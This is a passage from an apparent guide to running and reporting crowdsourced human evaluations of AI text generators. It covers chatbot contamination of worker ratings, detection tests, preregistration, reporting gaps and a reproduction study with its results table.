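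The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Zhang and colleagues say that their tests may miss people who use a chatbot to improve their own answers, whereas *A Penny for Your Prompts* looked for this kind of use. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, but people also do this for reasons other than using a chatbot. The two independent studies that tested Prolific with stricter criteria suggest a rate below 10%. Mechanical Turk was much worse in every comparison. Some of its workers may have moved to other platforms since it closed, so these estimates could already be out of date.

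### What chatbot answers do to ratings of AI text

If a worker pastes two answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the team pays for a human rating but gets an AI's. This does more harm than random clicking because the chatbot's ratings can consistently favor one system. Suppose a tenth of the workers use the same chatbot, which rates system B one point above system A, while the other workers see no difference. B's average rating will then be about 0.1 points higher than A's, and recruiting more workers won't remove this bias. A within-subjects design corrects for the chatbot rating all answers too generously, but not for it favoring B. The mixed-effects model also wrongly treats these workers' preferences as independent, when they come from the same chatbot.

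The harm is greatest in a study that tests whether an AI judge agrees with people. If some of the "human" ratings come from a similar model, the judge will look better than it is.

The closest evidence on bias comes from Zhang and colleagues, who asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Responses that failed their tests had an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those that passed. Flagged responses can therefore change an average substantially, but this result doesn't show which chat assistant would benefit, because people who use AI to complete surveys presumably find it acceptable.

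Ratings are also harder to check for LLM use than written answers, because detectors trained on writing style have little to analyze when the response is only a number. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) describes this problem and proposes scoring workers on how much information their responses contain beyond what language models would supply.

The team can add a question that participants must answer by typing, such as the reason for one of their ratings. Typing patterns were the most effective test in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and flagged none of the people who took part in person. Blocking copy and paste is less promising. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, at least 27.5% of Mechanical Turk participants still seemed to have used a language model despite the block, and 29.4% gave one-word or irrelevant answers. The team can also simply ask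 participants not to use AI. None of the 50 Prolific participants who received this request was suspected of using it, compared with four of the 50 who didn't, though a difference that small could be chance.

No test will work for long once cheats know about it. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests evaded every one its designer tried to beat, but it cost $6.23 per survey and each survey paid $1, so using it would lose money. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, expect falling costs to remove that protection. They also warn that strict identity checks could drive away people who have reasons to avoid them, leaving a less representative sample.

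### Piloting and preregistration

A pilot with a few dozen workers can also reveal unclear instructions or a variant that makes people leave, and it gives realistic completion times for setting pay. The team should fix any problems it finds and exclude the pilot ratings from the main analysis.

The team should then *preregister* the study by posting a dated plan before collecting any ratings. The plan should state the main comparisons, the number of workers and prompts, the exclusion rules, the statistical model, and how the team will handle dropout. The team can still explore the data in other ways if it labels those results as exploratory.

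### What papers leave out

Readers often can't tell whether researchers took any of these precautions. Van der Lee and colleagues reviewed papers from 2018 and found that they rarely gave design details such as item order. Only 55% gave the number of participants, and 18% described the participants. Karpinska and colleagues examined 45 papers that had used Mechanical Turk between 2018 and 2020, and found that 32 didn't report workers' qualifications and 35 didn't report pay.

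Missing details also make studies hard to repeat. Mahamood (2023), in *Reproduction of Human Evaluations in "It's not Rocket Science"*, cites estimates that as few as 5% of papers are repeatable without significant barriers, or 20% with the authors' help. Mahamood tried to repeat a study in which Mechanical Turk workers judged whether continuations of short stories were plausible. The original researchers cooperated, but one of the two task pages was missing and the other was incomplete. The original paper also omitted how many workers took part and how the researchers chose them.

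The table shows the percentage of continuations that most workers found plausible. The stories contained either idioms or similes.

| Source of continuation | Idioms, original | Idioms, repeat | Similes, original | Similes, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 56 | 58 | 60 | 64 |
| Context model | 68 | 83 | 68 | 48 |
| Literal model | 48 | 67 | 76 | 64 |
| People | 80 | 81 | 88 | 84 |

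Mahamood calls this a partial success. The scores for people and the baseline hardly changed, and the context model again beat the literal model on idioms and lost to it on similes. But neither new model beat the baseline on similes in the repeat, although both had in the original study. Agreement between workers also fell from 0.68 to 0.39.

These samples are too small for firm conclusions. With 25 simile stories, the context model's fall from 68% to 48% is a net change of only five verdicts. Mahamood says the repeat of the idiom task used 17 stories, but the percentages reported for the repeat could come from 12 stories and not from 17.

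Mistakes in an experiment can also be invisible in the published paper. Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, found flaws in every experiment they had selected for a coordinated set of repeat studies. Some researchers had loaded the wrong system's outputs, excluded participants without a fixed rule, or published numbers that didn't match their data.

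### What to report

Anyone judging a comparison of text generators should be able to find the following in the paper or its supplement:

- which versions of the systems produced the outputs, how the researchers chose the prompts, and how many outputs each system gave per prompt;
- how many systems each worker rated, whether prompts repeated, and how many outputs shared a screen;
- how the study assigned workers to lists and ordered the outputs;
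- the exact instructions, questions and scale labels;
- the platform, dates, qualifications, pay and typical completion time;
- how many workers started, finished and were left after exclusions, separately for each condition in a between-subjects study;
- the exclusion rules, when the researchers set them, and how they checked for AI use;
- the number of workers, prompts and ratings, and the most ratings that any one worker gave;
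- the planned comparisons, the statistical model, and how both allow for workers and prompts;
- each difference with its confidence interval, including the ones that were not significant;
- where to find the preregistered plan, the outputs, the task pages, the anonymised ratings and the analysis code.
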